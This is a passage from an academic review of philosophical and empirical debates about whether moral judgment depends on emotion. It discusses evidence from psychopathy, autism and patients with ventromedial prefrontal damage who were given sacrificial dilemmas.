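The philosopher Jesse Prinz used the same evidence to defend the constitutive claim. He holds that believing murder is wrong means having a lasting disposition, which he calls a sentiment, to feel disapproval towards murder. Rosenberg Larsen explains that a person with this sentiment need not feel anything while saying that murder is wrong. But if she watched a murder and felt no disapproval, Prinz would conclude that she had never believed it was wrong.

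Prinz illustrates the point with an imaginary woman, Mary, who grows up alone without any moral feelings and then studies the great moral philosophers. She learns to calculate which act produces the most pleasure and to check whether everyone could follow a rule. According to Prinz, she still does not believe that killing is wrong, and will not until the thought of killing disturbs her. He thinks psychopaths are in a similar position. In 2007 he wrote that they only seem to understand morality and that "they do not possess moral concepts", or at least none like other people's.

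Blair's data don't fit this conclusion well. A person who had only the concept of a convention should say that the teacher can permit anything, and the psychopaths said nearly the opposite. Prinz therefore has to rely on Blair's explanation that they were trying to look reformed. The psychopaths in the 1997 experiment also had some response to crying faces, though it was weaker than usual. Rosenberg Larsen, who is sympathetic to emotional theories of psychopathy, thinks their defenders should drop the assumption that psychopaths have no emotions. A partial loss of emotion should then lead to a partial difference in moral judgment, rather than the complete incapacity that Prinz describes.

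Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, argues that psychopaths defer to other people's standards when they answer moral questions, because they plainly give neither "the rules" nor anyone's welfare any weight in their own decisions. If so, a lack of feeling alone cannot explain their mistakes, since a man who knows exactly what others feel but is unmoved by it should be able to copy their verdicts and reasons almost perfectly. Finlay concludes that psychopaths often do not *understand* other people's emotions, though an observant one might make up for this by careful study. On this view, Blair's task measured how well the men had studied ordinary morality, and their poor results do not show whether a moral judgment has to contain a feeling.

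### The rationalist replies

Rationalists mostly attacked the premise that psychopaths reason normally. Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that psychopaths have impaired practical reason, the kind people use to decide what to do, and that rationalists can therefore explain psychopaths' moral failings as well as sentimentalists can. One of Robert Hare's stories illustrates the defect. A man on his way to a party wanted some beer but had forgotten his wallet. He beat and robbed an attendant rather than take the short walk home to get it.

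Laboratory studies provide similar evidence. Psychopaths concentrate on their current goal and tend to miss information unrelated to it. Once they have learned that a response brings a reward, they are slow to give it up when it starts to bring punishment. According to Maibom, this could affect morality quite directly. Someone preoccupied with what he wants may not consider the welfare of people in his way, or ask, as Kant required, whether everyone could act as he is about to.

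This account plausibly explains why psychopaths do wrong, but less plausibly why they failed Blair's task. In the interview, each man considered one short story at a time and had no reward to pursue. Narrow attention might explain why he left the victim out of his justifications, but it does not obviously explain why he denied that a teacher can let children talk. EVR raises a further difficulty, because he made a series of disastrous practical decisions yet still reasoned about moral problems at a high level. Maibom could answer that EVR had learned morality before his operation, whereas psychopaths have reasoned badly since childhood. That answer would make her explanation developmental, a change sentimentalists have also had to make to account for EVR.

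Opponents also deny that psychopaths reason very badly. Wonderly, in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, writes that they can do basic means-end reasoning, and often the sophisticated kind needed to manipulate people. But Maibom's argument doesn't require psychopaths to be unable to reason, since sentimentalists also rely on a partial deficit.

Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, considers an empirical argument like Nichols's and concludes that the evidence is perfectly compatible with rationalism. She had argued earlier that psychopaths do not really grasp what it is to have an end, a goal that gives a person reasons over time. Someone who decides to become a nurse normally sees that as a reason to study tonight and again next week. Cleckley's young woman, by contrast, wrote to her psychiatrist about her new life and promptly abandoned it. In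 Kennett's view, someone who cannot see her own goals as a source of reasons is unlikely to see other people's goals that way, so a single fault would explain both her imprudence and her disregard for others.

Finlay, however, suggests that prudence and altruism both depend on vividly imagining the feelings of someone who is not present, whether a stranger or oneself in ten years' time. If psychopaths cannot do this, they will neglect their own future for much the same partly emotional reason that they neglect their victims. The evidence Kennett uses to explain their immorality by poor reasoning would then support this rival explanation equally well.

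Zavaliy (2012), in *On Rational Amoralists*, argues against replies of this type that calling psychopaths irrational is either empirically false or conceptually problematic. If "irrational" means bad at getting what one wants, many psychopaths are not irrational. If it means failing to treat other people's interests as reasons, psychopaths are irrational by definition, and the rationalist has not discovered a separate defect that explains their immorality. Maibom's reply avoids the second problem because attention and learning from punishment can be measured without mentioning morality. Kennett's is more vulnerable to it because it is harder to find evidence that somebody does not understand ends, other than the conduct she wants to explain.

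Rationalists can also accept that psychopaths' main deficit is emotional. Coates (2017) does so in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy* and argues, using Damasio's work, that people need emotions to respond to reasons at all. Moral rules could then still be rules of reason, and psychopaths would fail to recognize them because they lack emotion. This keeps the rationalist claim about what makes acts right or wrong but gives up the one at issue here, that a person could in principle make moral judgments without emotion.

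The philosopher Zarpentine draws the opposite conclusion from such cases. He thinks rational amoralists threaten the claim that reason requires people to be moral. He warns that anyone who rejects this claim but still insists that moral requirements are by definition requirements of reason will have to give up morality too, and he would rather give up rationalism.

### Doubts about the task

Both sides in this exchange assumed that the moral/conventional task measures moral judgment. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues challenged this in 2007. They objected that researchers had nearly always used schoolyard misdeeds, so they asked adults in an online survey about other kinds of harm. In one story, a ship's officer whips a sailor for being drunk on duty. Many more people accepted the whipping when the story was set 300 years ago, when whipping was a common punishment at sea, than when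 it was set in the present. In another story, about the physical abuse of soldiers in training, more people accepted the abuse if the authorities had approved it.

Blair (2007) defines moral transgressions by their consequences for other people's rights and welfare, and says that healthy people across cultures distinguish them from breaches of convention. But many ordinary adults say that whether it is wrong to whip a sailor depends on the century in which it happens, even though the whipping hurts him just as much in either one. Their answers conflict with Turiel's criteria.

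Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza replied in 2009 that injustice matters, rather than harm as such. People who accept the whipping on the old ship may think that the sailor knew the penalty when he signed on, or that there was no other way to keep order at sea. They would then not see it as a violation of his rights. In the researchers' own survey, people who did see an injustice generally continued to call the act wrong whatever the authority or period. Levy's example of boxers fits this reply, since boxers consent to being punched and so are not wronged by it.

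The reply preserves a link between morality and independence from authority, but it means that an experimenter can no longer sort the stories in advance by whether somebody gets hurt, and has to ask whether the person answering sees an injustice. Kelly's co-authors also found, in a survey of seven societies published in 2015, that people tended to judge harmful acts less severely if the acts had happened long ago or far away, or if an authority had approved them. That result does not show that most people would accept such acts, since people can judge an act less severely and still think it wrong.

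The criteria of seriousness and harm also do not always go together in everyday cases. Levy observes that a pinch hurts its victim but is much less serious than parking across a motorway entrance at rush hour. He also notes that some people consider authority essential to morality, believing, for example, that acts are wrong because God forbids them.

This doesn't overturn Blair's finding, because he used the schoolyard stories, on which most people give the expected answers, as his comparison group did. Kelly and his colleagues weakened Nichols's first premise, that a person's answers show whether he can make moral judgments. Someone who thinks that whipping sailors was acceptable in 1700 gives the wrong answer by Turiel's criteria, but she has clearly made a moral judgment. A devout man who believes that God commands children to obey every school rule, and that no teacher may waive one,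 would answer the authority question much as Blair's psychopaths did.

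## Autistic moral agency as a counterexample to Hume, 1996 to 2011

Psychologists in the 1990s described both autistic people and psychopaths as lacking empathy, yet many autistic people care a great deal about doing the right thing. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett used this contrast to argue against Hume in *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002). She later defended rationalism against the evidence from psychopaths.

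Her subject is moral agency, the capacity to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Agency takes more than moral judgment, because someone might reach the right verdict and not care about it. But it does require judgment, so if people without empathy can be moral agents, they can also make moral judgments.

### Kennett's argument

Kennett thinks of empathy as a process with two stages, as Bollard explains in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency* (2013). A person imagines being in someone else's position, and then catches the feeling. For example, a woman hears that a colleague has lost his job, pictures him telling his family, and starts to feel some of his dread. Hume called something close to this "sympathy" and thought that morality rested on it. Kennett's case against him goes roughly like this:

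1. Psychopaths are indifferent to morality. (Empirical)
2. Autistic people lack empathy at least as much as psychopaths do. (Empirical)
3. If empathy were the source of moral concern, autistic people would be as indifferent as psychopaths. (Philosophical)
4. Many autistic people are not indifferent. *Psychopathy, Mindreading, and Moral Responsibility* (2010) quotes Kennett's description of them as "conscientious, though often clumsy, moral agents". (Empirical)
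5. So empathy is not the source of moral concern, and a lack of it does not explain why psychopaths are indifferent. (Follows from the first four)
6. Autistic people have a concern to act on reasons that psychopaths lack. Kennett, following Kant, calls it reverence for reason. (Her explanation of the contrast, and partly empirical)

Kennett limited the argument to autistic people whom researchers then called high-functioning, and supported it with their own accounts. Temple Grandin, an autistic animal scientist, found other people's complex emotions so bewildering that she felt like "an anthropologist on Mars". She built a mental library of scenes, like videotapes, of how people had behaved in different situations. She learned to predict what someone would do next by replaying and comparing these scenes. Unlike Levy's comparison with an anthropologist, Grandin's was about understanding other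 people and does not imply that she had no moral views of her own.

Bollard doubts that Grandin's method is evidence of reverence for reason. A person can work out that a visitor is tired without recognising a duty to help him. Grandin may have studied people simply to make the world easier to understand.

Jim Sinclair, an autistic writer, described needing "a separate translation code for every person I meet". Sinclair once met someone sobbing with grief who could not answer questions about what would help. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that doing something would be better than doing nothing, but did not know what to do. Eventually Sinclair realised that the person needed to be touched. Kennett takes this as an example of someone who treats another person's distress as a reason to act and is determined to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be.

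But Bollard points out that at least three motives would explain what Sinclair did. Sinclair may have wanted to do what was right, which is Kennett's reading. Sinclair may instead have wanted to do what people usually do when somebody cries, perhaps to fit in. Or the crying may have moved Sinclair, who then tried to work out how to comfort the person. We can't tell from the story which motive Sinclair had, but only the first is reverence for reason, and the third looks much like the empathy that Kennett says is missing.

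### Autistic children and the crying victim

Experiments on moral judgment avoid some of this uncertainty about motives. In 1996 Blair gave the moral/conventional task to two groups of autistic children. One group could pass false belief tasks, which test whether a child understands that someone else can hold a mistaken belief, and the other group could not. Both groups distinguished moral from conventional offences.

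This is evidence that children can draw the distinction without being good at working out what other people think. It fits Kennett's argument, but Blair attributed it to emotion. He suggested that autistic children still react to signs of distress, a response he thought psychopaths lack, and that this reaction is enough to make hitting seem different from talking in class, even if the child cannot take the victim's perspective.

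In *Transgressors, victims, and cry babies* (2006), Leslie, Mallon and DiCorcia worried that such answers might not be moral judgments. A child might call hair-pulling bad simply because the victim cries, and would still call it bad if the teacher allowed it, since permission does not make it hurt any less. They called this the "knee jerk" hypothesis and noted that nobody had ruled it out for non-autistic children either.

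Their test was a story about a "cry baby". James and Tammy each have a cookie, and James wants both. The teacher says anybody can eat their own cookie. Tammy eats hers, and James bursts into tears. If a child's tears are enough to make an act seem bad, children should condemn Tammy for eating her own cookie.

The researchers told this story and two others, about hair-pulling and wearing pyjamas to school, to 17 autistic children and 15 typically developing four- and five-year-olds. The autistic children were about twelve on average, but their vocabulary was typical of a five-year-old, and none had passed both false belief tasks. The researchers scored "not OK" as −1 and "OK" as +1. Once the teacher had allowed the act, hair-pulling averaged −0.41 in both groups and wearing pyjamas averaged zero. Both groups judged eating the cookie much more favourably than pulling hair, although both acts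 made somebody cry.

So the children seem to have considered whether Tammy had a right to her cookie, rather than just reacting to tears. This fits the view of Sousa and his colleagues that people respond to injustice and not to harm as such. The result is also a problem for any theory on which distress leads straight to a moral verdict. Blair could still say that distress first taught the children to care about hurting people, and that they later learned when crying is unreasonable.

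The support for the moral/conventional distinction is weaker. In both groups, the teacher's permission shifted the verdicts on hair-pulling and pyjamas by about the same amount, though the final verdicts on the two acts differed. Turiel's criteria would predict a larger shift for pyjamas. The researchers also used only two stories of each kind, and only seven of the autistic children heard the second set.

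Leslie and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment with 19 autistic children and 45 children aged three to five. Some heard about a girl who hits another over a toy bear, and others about a girl who shares her candy. The autistic children judged the hitting bad and the sharing good, much as the four- and five-year-olds did. Their scores on false belief questions barely predicted their moral judgments. Most of the autistic children had much lower verbal ability than the adults Kennett wrote about, which makes it harder to argue that they had reasoned their way to moral rules.

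### Accidents and intentions

Stories about hair-pulling do not require a child to think hard about the character's state of mind, because the character plainly means to hurt someone. Moran, Young and colleagues (2011), in *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism*, gave 13 autistic adults and 15 non-autistic adults stories in which a character's intention might not match the outcome. In one, a visitor to a chemical factory serves someone a white powder. The powder is either sugar or poison, and the visitor may believe it is either, which gives four versions: a harmless act, an accident, a failed attempt to harm and a successful one. Each participant rated six stories of each kind on a scale from 1 (completely forbidden) to 7 (completely permissible).

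When the character meant no harm, the autistic adults' permissibility ratings averaged 4.59, compared with 5.54 in the comparison group. The difference came from the accidents, which the autistic group judged less permissible. The groups did not differ reliably on harmless acts, failed attempts or deliberate harm. The comparison group judged accidents more permissible than failed attempts. The autistic group showed no reliable difference between the two, though 13 people are too few to establish that they saw none.

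These autistic adults had an average IQ of 120 and did as well as other adults on a false belief task. Moran and colleagues therefore think the adults' difficulty lay in using what they knew about a person's beliefs when the outcome was bad. Patients with vmPFC damage showed the opposite pattern on the same stories, excusing failed attempts to cause harm.

The paper's title calls the autistic adults impaired, but the researchers concede in the text that these stories have no truly correct answers. For example, someone might reasonably think that a visitor to a chemical factory should check what a white powder is before serving it. The autistic group's judgments differed from the comparison group's, but showing that they were worse requires a further argument.

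The autistic adults gave more weight to the victim's death, which someone indifferent to victims would have no obvious reason to do. *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments* attributes such verdicts to a weak grasp of the agent's innocent intention, which cannot outweigh a strong emotional response to the victim's suffering. If that is correct, the autistic participants judged accidents harshly partly because they reacted to suffering, which counts against the claim that they lack empathy altogether.

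The same paper's overview of earlier research reports that autistic participants judged accidents more harshly in several studies, with one by Baez and colleagues as an exception. It also concludes that the moral/conventional distinction is substantially intact in autistic children and adults. *The Role of Causal and Intentional Judgments in Moral Reasoning* used wordless cartoons of an attack, an accident or a coincidence. Autistic adults judged suffering and causation as others did, and differed only subtly on intention and morality. The difference over accidents therefore seems real but modest, and may depend on how a study presents the case.

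### The reasons autistic adults give

Zalla, Barlassina and colleagues objected that the studies of autistic children had not asked why the acts were wrong. In *Moral judgment in adults with autism spectrum disorders* (2011), they asked 20 autistic adults and 33 others in France this question about six of Nichols's stories. Two stories described moral violations, two conventional violations and two disgusting ones, including the story about the spitting dinner guest.

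| | Autistic adults | Comparison adults |
|---|---|---|
| Still wrong if the authority allows it: moral (out of 2) | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Still wrong if the authority allows it: disgusting (out of 2) | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Still wrong if the authority allows it: conventional (out of 2) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Seriousness: moral (out of 14) | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Seriousness: disgusting (out of 14) | 11.2 | 9.1 |
| Seriousness: conventional (out of 14) | 8.5 | 5.6 |
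| Moral acts: reasons about someone's welfare | 37% | 77% |
| Moral acts: reasons about rules | 43% | 11% |

The autistic adults distinguished moral from conventional offences on the authority question about as clearly as the comparison group did. They considered hitting and hair-pulling as serious as that group did, but the conventional and disgusting acts more serious. When they explained why the moral acts were wrong, they mentioned rules more often and the victim's welfare less often.

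Blair's psychopathic men had also mentioned victims less than his comparison group did, which was one reason he thought they did not understand morality. But the autistic adults justified their judgments similarly while passing the rest of the task. A person who says that hitting is against the rules may therefore still care about the victim and simply find rules easier to put into words. This possibility also weakens Blair's inference about the psychopathic men.

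Zalla and colleagues suggest that autistic adults rely on explicit rules to make up for difficulty with other people's mental states. In support, they found that autistic adults who did worse on questions about a speaker's mistaken belief tended to rate offences as more serious (correlation −0.50). *Moral and social reasoning in autism spectrum disorders* (2012) found instead that non-autistic participants appealed to abstract rules more often, while autistic participants were more likely to condemn an act without giving a specific reason. Both groups thought conventional offences depended more on context than moral offences did, although the autistic group drew this contrast less sharply. Both studies suggest that the groups explain their verdicts differently, but only the first suggests that autistic people are especially inclined to cite rules.

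### Do autistic people lack empathy?

The strongest objection to Kennett is that autistic people have trouble mainly with cognitive empathy, whereas psychopaths are deficient in affective empathy. Sinclair described the autistic difficulty as "not understanding rather than not caring".

Bollard defends this reading with an experiment in which parents pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than others to notice, but those who noticed responded emotionally and offered comfort as often as the other children. Grandin likewise failed to see that Sacks was tired and thirsty after a long journey, but his story of a young man whose violent tics led him to gouge out his own eyes affected her deeply.

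Leslie and colleagues cite research by the same group as evidence that autistic children show little affective empathy. A child who keeps playing while his mother cries out may be unmoved, or he may not have noticed. The researchers have to find out whether he noticed before they can draw conclusions about his feelings.

If Bollard is right, Kennett's comparison fails as a counterexample to Hume. Autistic people could be conscientious because they care about others' suffering once they recognise it, and psychopaths could be indifferent because they lack that concern, as a Humean would expect.

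Other philosophers agreed with Kennett that autistic people lack empathy but drew a bleaker conclusion. *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020), by an autistic author, reports that Deborah Barnbaum denies autistic people any moral capacity and excludes them from the moral community. Barnbaum concludes that autistic people cannot be moral agents because she assumes that morality needs empathy. Kennett instead infers from autistic people's evident conscientiousness that morality does not need empathy. The experiments support Kennett here, since even autistic children who fail false belief tasks make basic moral judgments.

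### A need for order

Victoria McGeer accepted that many autistic people are moral agents but doubted that reason alone moves them. *Varieties of moral agency* (McGeer, 2008) proposes that moral concern can grow from several kinds of feeling, including compassion for other people, concern for one's place in a social group, and a desire for things to be in order, as they ought to be. McGeer thinks the desire for order is especially important in autism. Someone who finds everyday life noisy and unpredictable may be upset when a driver jumps a queue or a friend breaks a promise, without picturing how anyone else feels about it.

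On this proposal, Kennett would be right that moral concern need not come from empathy, but wrong to infer that it does not come from emotion. Other sentimentalists could say the same. Prinz, for example, bases moral judgment on disapproval and thinks people can disapprove of an act without empathising with its victim.

The later experiments only partly fit McGeer's proposal. A strong need for order would explain why the autistic adults in France judged conventional offences more severely than other people. It does not explain why they thought permission could excuse wearing pyjamas to school but not pulling someone's hair. Both acts disrupt a classroom, so the adults must have used something besides order to distinguish them, and concern for the child whose hair is pulled is an obvious candidate.

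### Morality or rule-following?

Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith ask in *Autism, Morality and Empathy* whether autism challenges Hume, and distinguish two stances towards other people. In the egocentric stance, a person thinks of others in relation to herself, as friends or strangers. In the allocentric stance, she takes a detached view of how people relate to one another. Similarly, "the café is on my left" locates the café relative to the speaker, while a street map locates it independently of where anyone is standing.

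They suggest that autistic people may be drawn to a detached, abstract view of society as a system of rules. If so, their good conduct might reflect respect for rules in general rather than concern for the people whom moral rules protect. For example, a boy might refuse to hit his sister because it is against the rules, just as he refuses to walk on the grass.

Simple rule-following does not explain the evidence well, because a child who valued rules only as rules would have no reason to treat the ban on hair-pulling as less dependent on the teacher than the ban on pyjamas. Recent work on honesty also counts against the idea that autistic people apply rules mechanically. In *Exploring lie frequency and emotional experiences of deceptive decision-making in autistic adults*, autistic adults reported lying about as often as other people in daily life, but expected to feel more guilt when they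 lied. In imagined situations, they were about as willing as others to tell lies that helped only themselves or only someone else, but less willing to tell lies that helped both. These self-reports and predictions may not match what the participants do, but they describe people who make exceptions to rules and expect to feel bad about it.

Caring about rules can also be a moral strength. *Responsible Agency and the Importance of Moral Audience* argues that autistic people depend less on social approval for particular moral judgments, and that applying rules consistently can protect them from a group that bends its rules for bad purposes. For example, an employee is right to report a fraud that her whole office has agreed to ignore, even if she seems rigid to her colleagues.

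### What is left of the argument

Kennett replied in *Reasons, Reverence, and Value* (2008), published in the same volume as McGeer's chapter and de Vignemont and Frith's. Kantians have a good answer to McGeer, because Kant calls reverence for the moral law a feeling, but one that, unlike other feelings, is produced by recognising the law. So a Kantian can accept that autistic people feel strongly about right and wrong, and still hold that their concern is moral because they see certain facts as reasons. A love of order might explain how someone came to care about promises, but she acts morally if she keeps a promise because she gave her word.

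This answer preserves the Kantian account of moral motivation but somewhat weakens the argument against Hume. If reverence is a feeling, conscientious autistic people are not examples of morality without emotion. The dispute is then about whether the feeling or the recognition of a reason comes first, which the evidence from autism does not settle.

Bollard goes further and argues that Kantians need affective empathy too. Kant said that people have an indirect duty to cultivate compassionate feelings, and should visit sickrooms and debtors' prisons instead of avoiding them. Bollard suggests that such feelings alert people to morally important facts, such as somebody's pain, before they reason about what to do. On this view, an autistic person who has to infer that a colleague is in pain could be doing her duty by making that effort.

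Kennett's argument still counts against the claim that moral concern depends on skill at imagining other people's minds. Autistic people who find this difficult can be conscientious, and children who fail false belief tasks can tell moral violations, such as hair-pulling, from conventional ones, such as wearing pyjamas. The argument does not refute the constitutive, causal or developmental claim about emotion, because the autistic participants may well have had the relevant emotions, both in childhood and when they gave their verdicts. To refute a Humean who bases morality on affective empathy, Kennett would need examples of people who know that a victim is suffering, feel nothing for her, and still care about treating her rightly.

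## Patients with vmPFC damage and sacrificial dilemmas, 2001 to 2011

Patients with vmPFC damage provide a better test than autistic people of whether moral judgment needs emotion, because doctors knew roughly which emotions these patients had lost and when. In 2001 nobody had yet tested a group of them on sacrificial dilemmas. Brain scans of healthy students gave researchers the idea of which dilemmas would be revealing and how the patients would answer them.

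### Greene's dual-process theory

In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene and his colleagues (2001) proposed that people judge the switch and footbridge cases differently because the thought of pushing someone to his death is more upsetting than the thought of pulling a switch. Philosophers had struggled to find a principle that allows a bystander to pull the switch but not to push the man. A ban on using a person as a means would forbid pushing the man and allow pulling the switch, since the person on the side track is merely in the way. However, it would also forbid turning the trolley onto a side track that loops back, where the trolley would still kill the five if the one person's body did not stop it, and most people approve of turning the trolley in that case too.

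To test this on other cases, they called a dilemma "personal" if the act would probably cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and the harm would not come merely from deflecting an existing threat. The footbridge case is personal, and so is taking one person's organs to give to five others. The switch case is "impersonal", as is keeping the money from a lost wallet. Non-moral dilemmas included whether to travel by bus or train.

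In each of two experiments, nine students lay in a scanner and judged 60 such actions appropriate or inappropriate. Personal dilemmas produced more activity than the other dilemmas in several areas that earlier research had linked to emotion. The students also took longer to call a personal harm appropriate than inappropriate, but showed no such difference on the other dilemmas. Greene compared this delay to what happens when people see the word "red" in green ink and have to name the colour of the ink, which they can do despite interference from an automatic response.

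Neither result is strong evidence that emotion changes the verdict. Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the reaction times in 2009 and traced the delay to a few dilemmas in which hardly anyone approved of the act. The brain activity could be a result of the verdict rather than its cause. The scanner also could not produce usable images of the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies on the underside of the frontal lobes and overlaps with the vmPFC.

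*The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), a further scanning study by Greene, Nystrom and colleagues, focused on difficult personal dilemmas. Brain areas associated with abstract reasoning and self-control were more active when people gave utilitarian answers. Greene took this as a sign that two systems compete in the brain, a quick emotional reaction against harming someone directly and slower reasoning about how many people would live. According to this dual-process theory, the emotional reaction usually prevails in the footbridge case, and a person who says "push him" has overridden it.

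The theory predicts that people whose emotional alarm is weak will accept more personal harms than other people, because less emotion interferes with their reasoning, but will answer impersonal and non-moral dilemmas normally. If emotion instead follows the verdict, as Huebner, Dwyer and Hauser later suggested it often does, losing emotion should not change any of the answers.

### The Iowa patients

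Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested this prediction in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007). They studied six patients from a University of Iowa registry who had all suffered damage to the vmPFC on both sides of the brain as adults. Four had had a burst aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery), and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other two. They compared these patients with 12 healthy people and 12 patients whose brain damage lay outside the areas thought important for emotion.

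The six patients had IQs between 84 and 143. All had abnormally weak skin conductance responses to emotionally charged pictures. A neuropsychologist who did not know the hypothesis rated their empathy, embarrassment and guilt in daily life, using interviews and reports from their families. Five of the patients had severe impairments in all three. The other had moderate impairments in empathy and embarrassment and a mild one in guilt, so the group still had some social emotion.

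Everyone read 50 scenarios adapted from Greene's set and answered a yes-or-no question about each. Koenigs and colleagues divided the 21 personal scenarios by how the comparison groups answered. Eight were "low-conflict", such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of looking after it. The comparison groups answered these unanimously, except for one healthy person who dissented on one scenario. The other 13 were "high-conflict", such as smothering a baby to save several people. The table gives the patients' odds of accepting the act relative to each comparison group's.

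| Scenarios | Number | Compared with healthy people | Compared with other brain-damaged patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | 18 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Impersonal | 11 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Personal, all | 21 | 2.81 times | 3.30 times |
| Personal, low-conflict | 8 | All six patients refused every time | All six patients refused every time |
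| Personal, high-conflict | 13 | 4.70 times | 5.38 times |

Odds are the number of people who say yes divided by the number who say no, so an odds ratio of 4.70 does not mean 4.7 times as many patients accepted the act. Suppose 30 percent of healthy people would smother the baby. Their odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 4.70 gives odds of about 2 for the patients, so about 67 percent of them would do it.

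In each of the 13 high-conflict scenarios, a larger share of the patients than of either comparison group accepted the act. The statistical support for this difference was weaker. After correction for multiple comparisons, the P value was 0.05 against the healthy group, right at the usual threshold, and 0.02 against the brain-damaged group. No large difference appeared on impersonal dilemmas, but six patients are too few to show that their answers were the same as other people's.

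### Rules for easy cases, emotion for hard ones

Koenigs and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that the patients relied on explicit norms. People know that they should not harm others and that it is good to do what benefits the most people. Abandoning a baby for convenience breaks the norm against harm and benefits only the parent, so a patient can reject it without any feeling. When smothering a baby would save a group, the two norms conflict. On this account, a social emotion such as compassion or anticipated guilt helps other people decide between them. The patients have little of that emotion, so they more often favor saving the most people.

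This explanation doesn't account for why the patients would favour saving more lives over the norm against harm. If nothing decided between the two norms, they might just as well answer at random. Dual-process theorists fill this gap by assuming that conscious reasoning normally favours saving more lives and that emotion normally holds it back. Other researchers have explained the patients' answers without that assumption, and critics dispute whether the answers labelled utilitarian really are.

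Another objection is anatomical. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a 2025 critique of the dual-process account, points out that the patients' damage included a frontal area that Greene had held responsible for the control that favours utilitarian decisions. If he was right about that area, damage to it should have made such decisions less common. The objection counts more against Greene's view of where this control is located than against the idea that weakened emotion changed the patients' verdicts.

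Healthy people rated the acts in the low-conflict and high-conflict scenarios as about equally emotional. In the low-conflict scenarios, the patients therefore condemned acts that would horrify most people, although they probably felt much less horror themselves. This is evidence against the strong causal claim that every such verdict requires a strong emotion at the time. It supports the weaker claim that emotion helps to determine some verdicts, those where norms conflict.

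The patients often gave unusual answers to the high-conflict scenarios. This makes it harder for defenders of the constitutive claim to say, as they could about EVR, that the patients were only repeating what they had learned before their injuries, because a patient who merely reported what other people think would have given the usual answers. The patients might still have applied a learned rule, such as "save as many as you can", without holding it as a moral conviction.

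Koenigs and colleagues describe their results as judgments of right and wrong, but the question on the screen began "Would you". *The role of social cognition in decision making*, a 2008 review, likewise says that participants in such studies indicate what ought to be done. If loss of emotion makes an act easier to imagine doing, it could change the patients' predictions of their own behaviour without changing their moral judgments.

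The same review raises a different problem, based on an experiment in which vmPFC patients played the Ultimatum Game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. The patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, apparently out of anger, and so gave up money. The review concludes that a simple change in emotional responsiveness cannot explain both results. It also notes that the game involved real money, whereas the dilemmas put nobody in real danger.

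Koenigs and colleagues answer that vmPFC damage weakens compassion and guilt, which the dilemmas would normally arouse, but leaves patients quick to anger when somebody frustrates them.

### The Italian experiments

*Selective deficit in personal moral judgment following damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Ciaramelli, Muccioli and colleagues, 2007), from a group in Italy, reported a similar result in the same year. The group gave personal, impersonal and non-moral dilemmas to seven patients with vmPFC damage and 12 healthy people. The patients were more willing to call personal violations acceptable, and did so more quickly, but answered the other dilemmas much as the healthy people did. Because the experiment compared the patients only with healthy people, it could not rule out that any brain damage would have the same effect. The Iowa experiment had largely ruled that out.

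Ciaramelli and colleagues suggest that patients with vmPFC damage lack a self-focused, anticipatory reaction. A healthy person who imagines pushing the man off the bridge may foresee how guilty she would feel afterwards and refuse for that reason. A different explanation is that she refuses because she shares the victim's distress. Losing either reaction would make vmPFC patients more willing to push.

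None of these experiments had measured what the patients felt while they considered a dilemma. Moretto, Làdavas and colleagues (2010) did so in *A psychophysiological investigation of moral judgment after ventromedial prefrontal damage* by recording skin conductance. Moretto's doctoral thesis, *Cognitive and Affective Processes in Social Actions and Decisions* (2010), describes the experiment in detail. Eight patients with vmPFC damage, seven patients with damage outside the frontal lobes and 18 healthy people each judged 45 dilemmas, 15 of each kind. They read each dilemma for 45 seconds and then answered a question, such as whether it was "appropriate" to push the stranger to save five people.

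| | vmPFC patients | Patients with other damage | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted personal acts | 59% | 30% | 32% |
| Accepted impersonal acts | 53% | 57% | 51% |
| Accepted non-moral acts | 57% | 51% | 52% |
| Time to accept a personal act | 5.3 s | 8.8 s | 5.0 s |
| Time to reject a personal act | 6.3 s | 5.7 s | 3.6 s |

Ten of the 15 personal dilemmas were high-conflict, and hardly anyone in any group accepted the act in the other five. The vmPFC patients must therefore have accepted between eight and nine of the ten high-conflict acts on average, compared with four or five in the other groups. This suggests that they leaned strongly towards saving more lives and were not just undecided. Because the question was about what was appropriate, the "Would you" wording cannot fully explain the Iowa result.

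The thesis states that the vmPFC patients approved personal violations faster than both comparison groups, but its figures show that the healthy group was slightly faster. The comparison groups took longer to accept a personal harm than to reject it, as Greene's theory predicts for anyone who has to override an emotional response, whereas the vmPFC patients showed no reliable difference between the two.

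Skin conductance followed the same pattern. Both comparison groups responded more strongly while reading a personal dilemma if they went on to accept the harm than if they went on to reject it. The vmPFC patients' response was about the same either way. Moretto and colleagues conclude that the vmPFC lets people anticipate the emotional consequences of a personal violation, and that this anticipation discourages them from approving it. In terms of Damasio's hypothesis, the patients lacked a somatic marker that would have labelled the harmful option as bad.

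Moretto also calculated how much stronger each healthy participant's response was before accepting a personal harm than before rejecting one. Those with a larger difference accepted fewer personal harms (correlation −0.64). Moretto found no such relation for impersonal dilemmas.

These measurements fit an emotional alarm, but there is another possible explanation. Healthy people who accepted many personal harms showed the reverse pattern, with stronger responses before they *rejected* one. Skin conductance may therefore have risen before any answer that was difficult or unusual for the person giving it. If so, greater arousal before accepting a harm would be a sign of conflict, and not necessarily of horror at the act.

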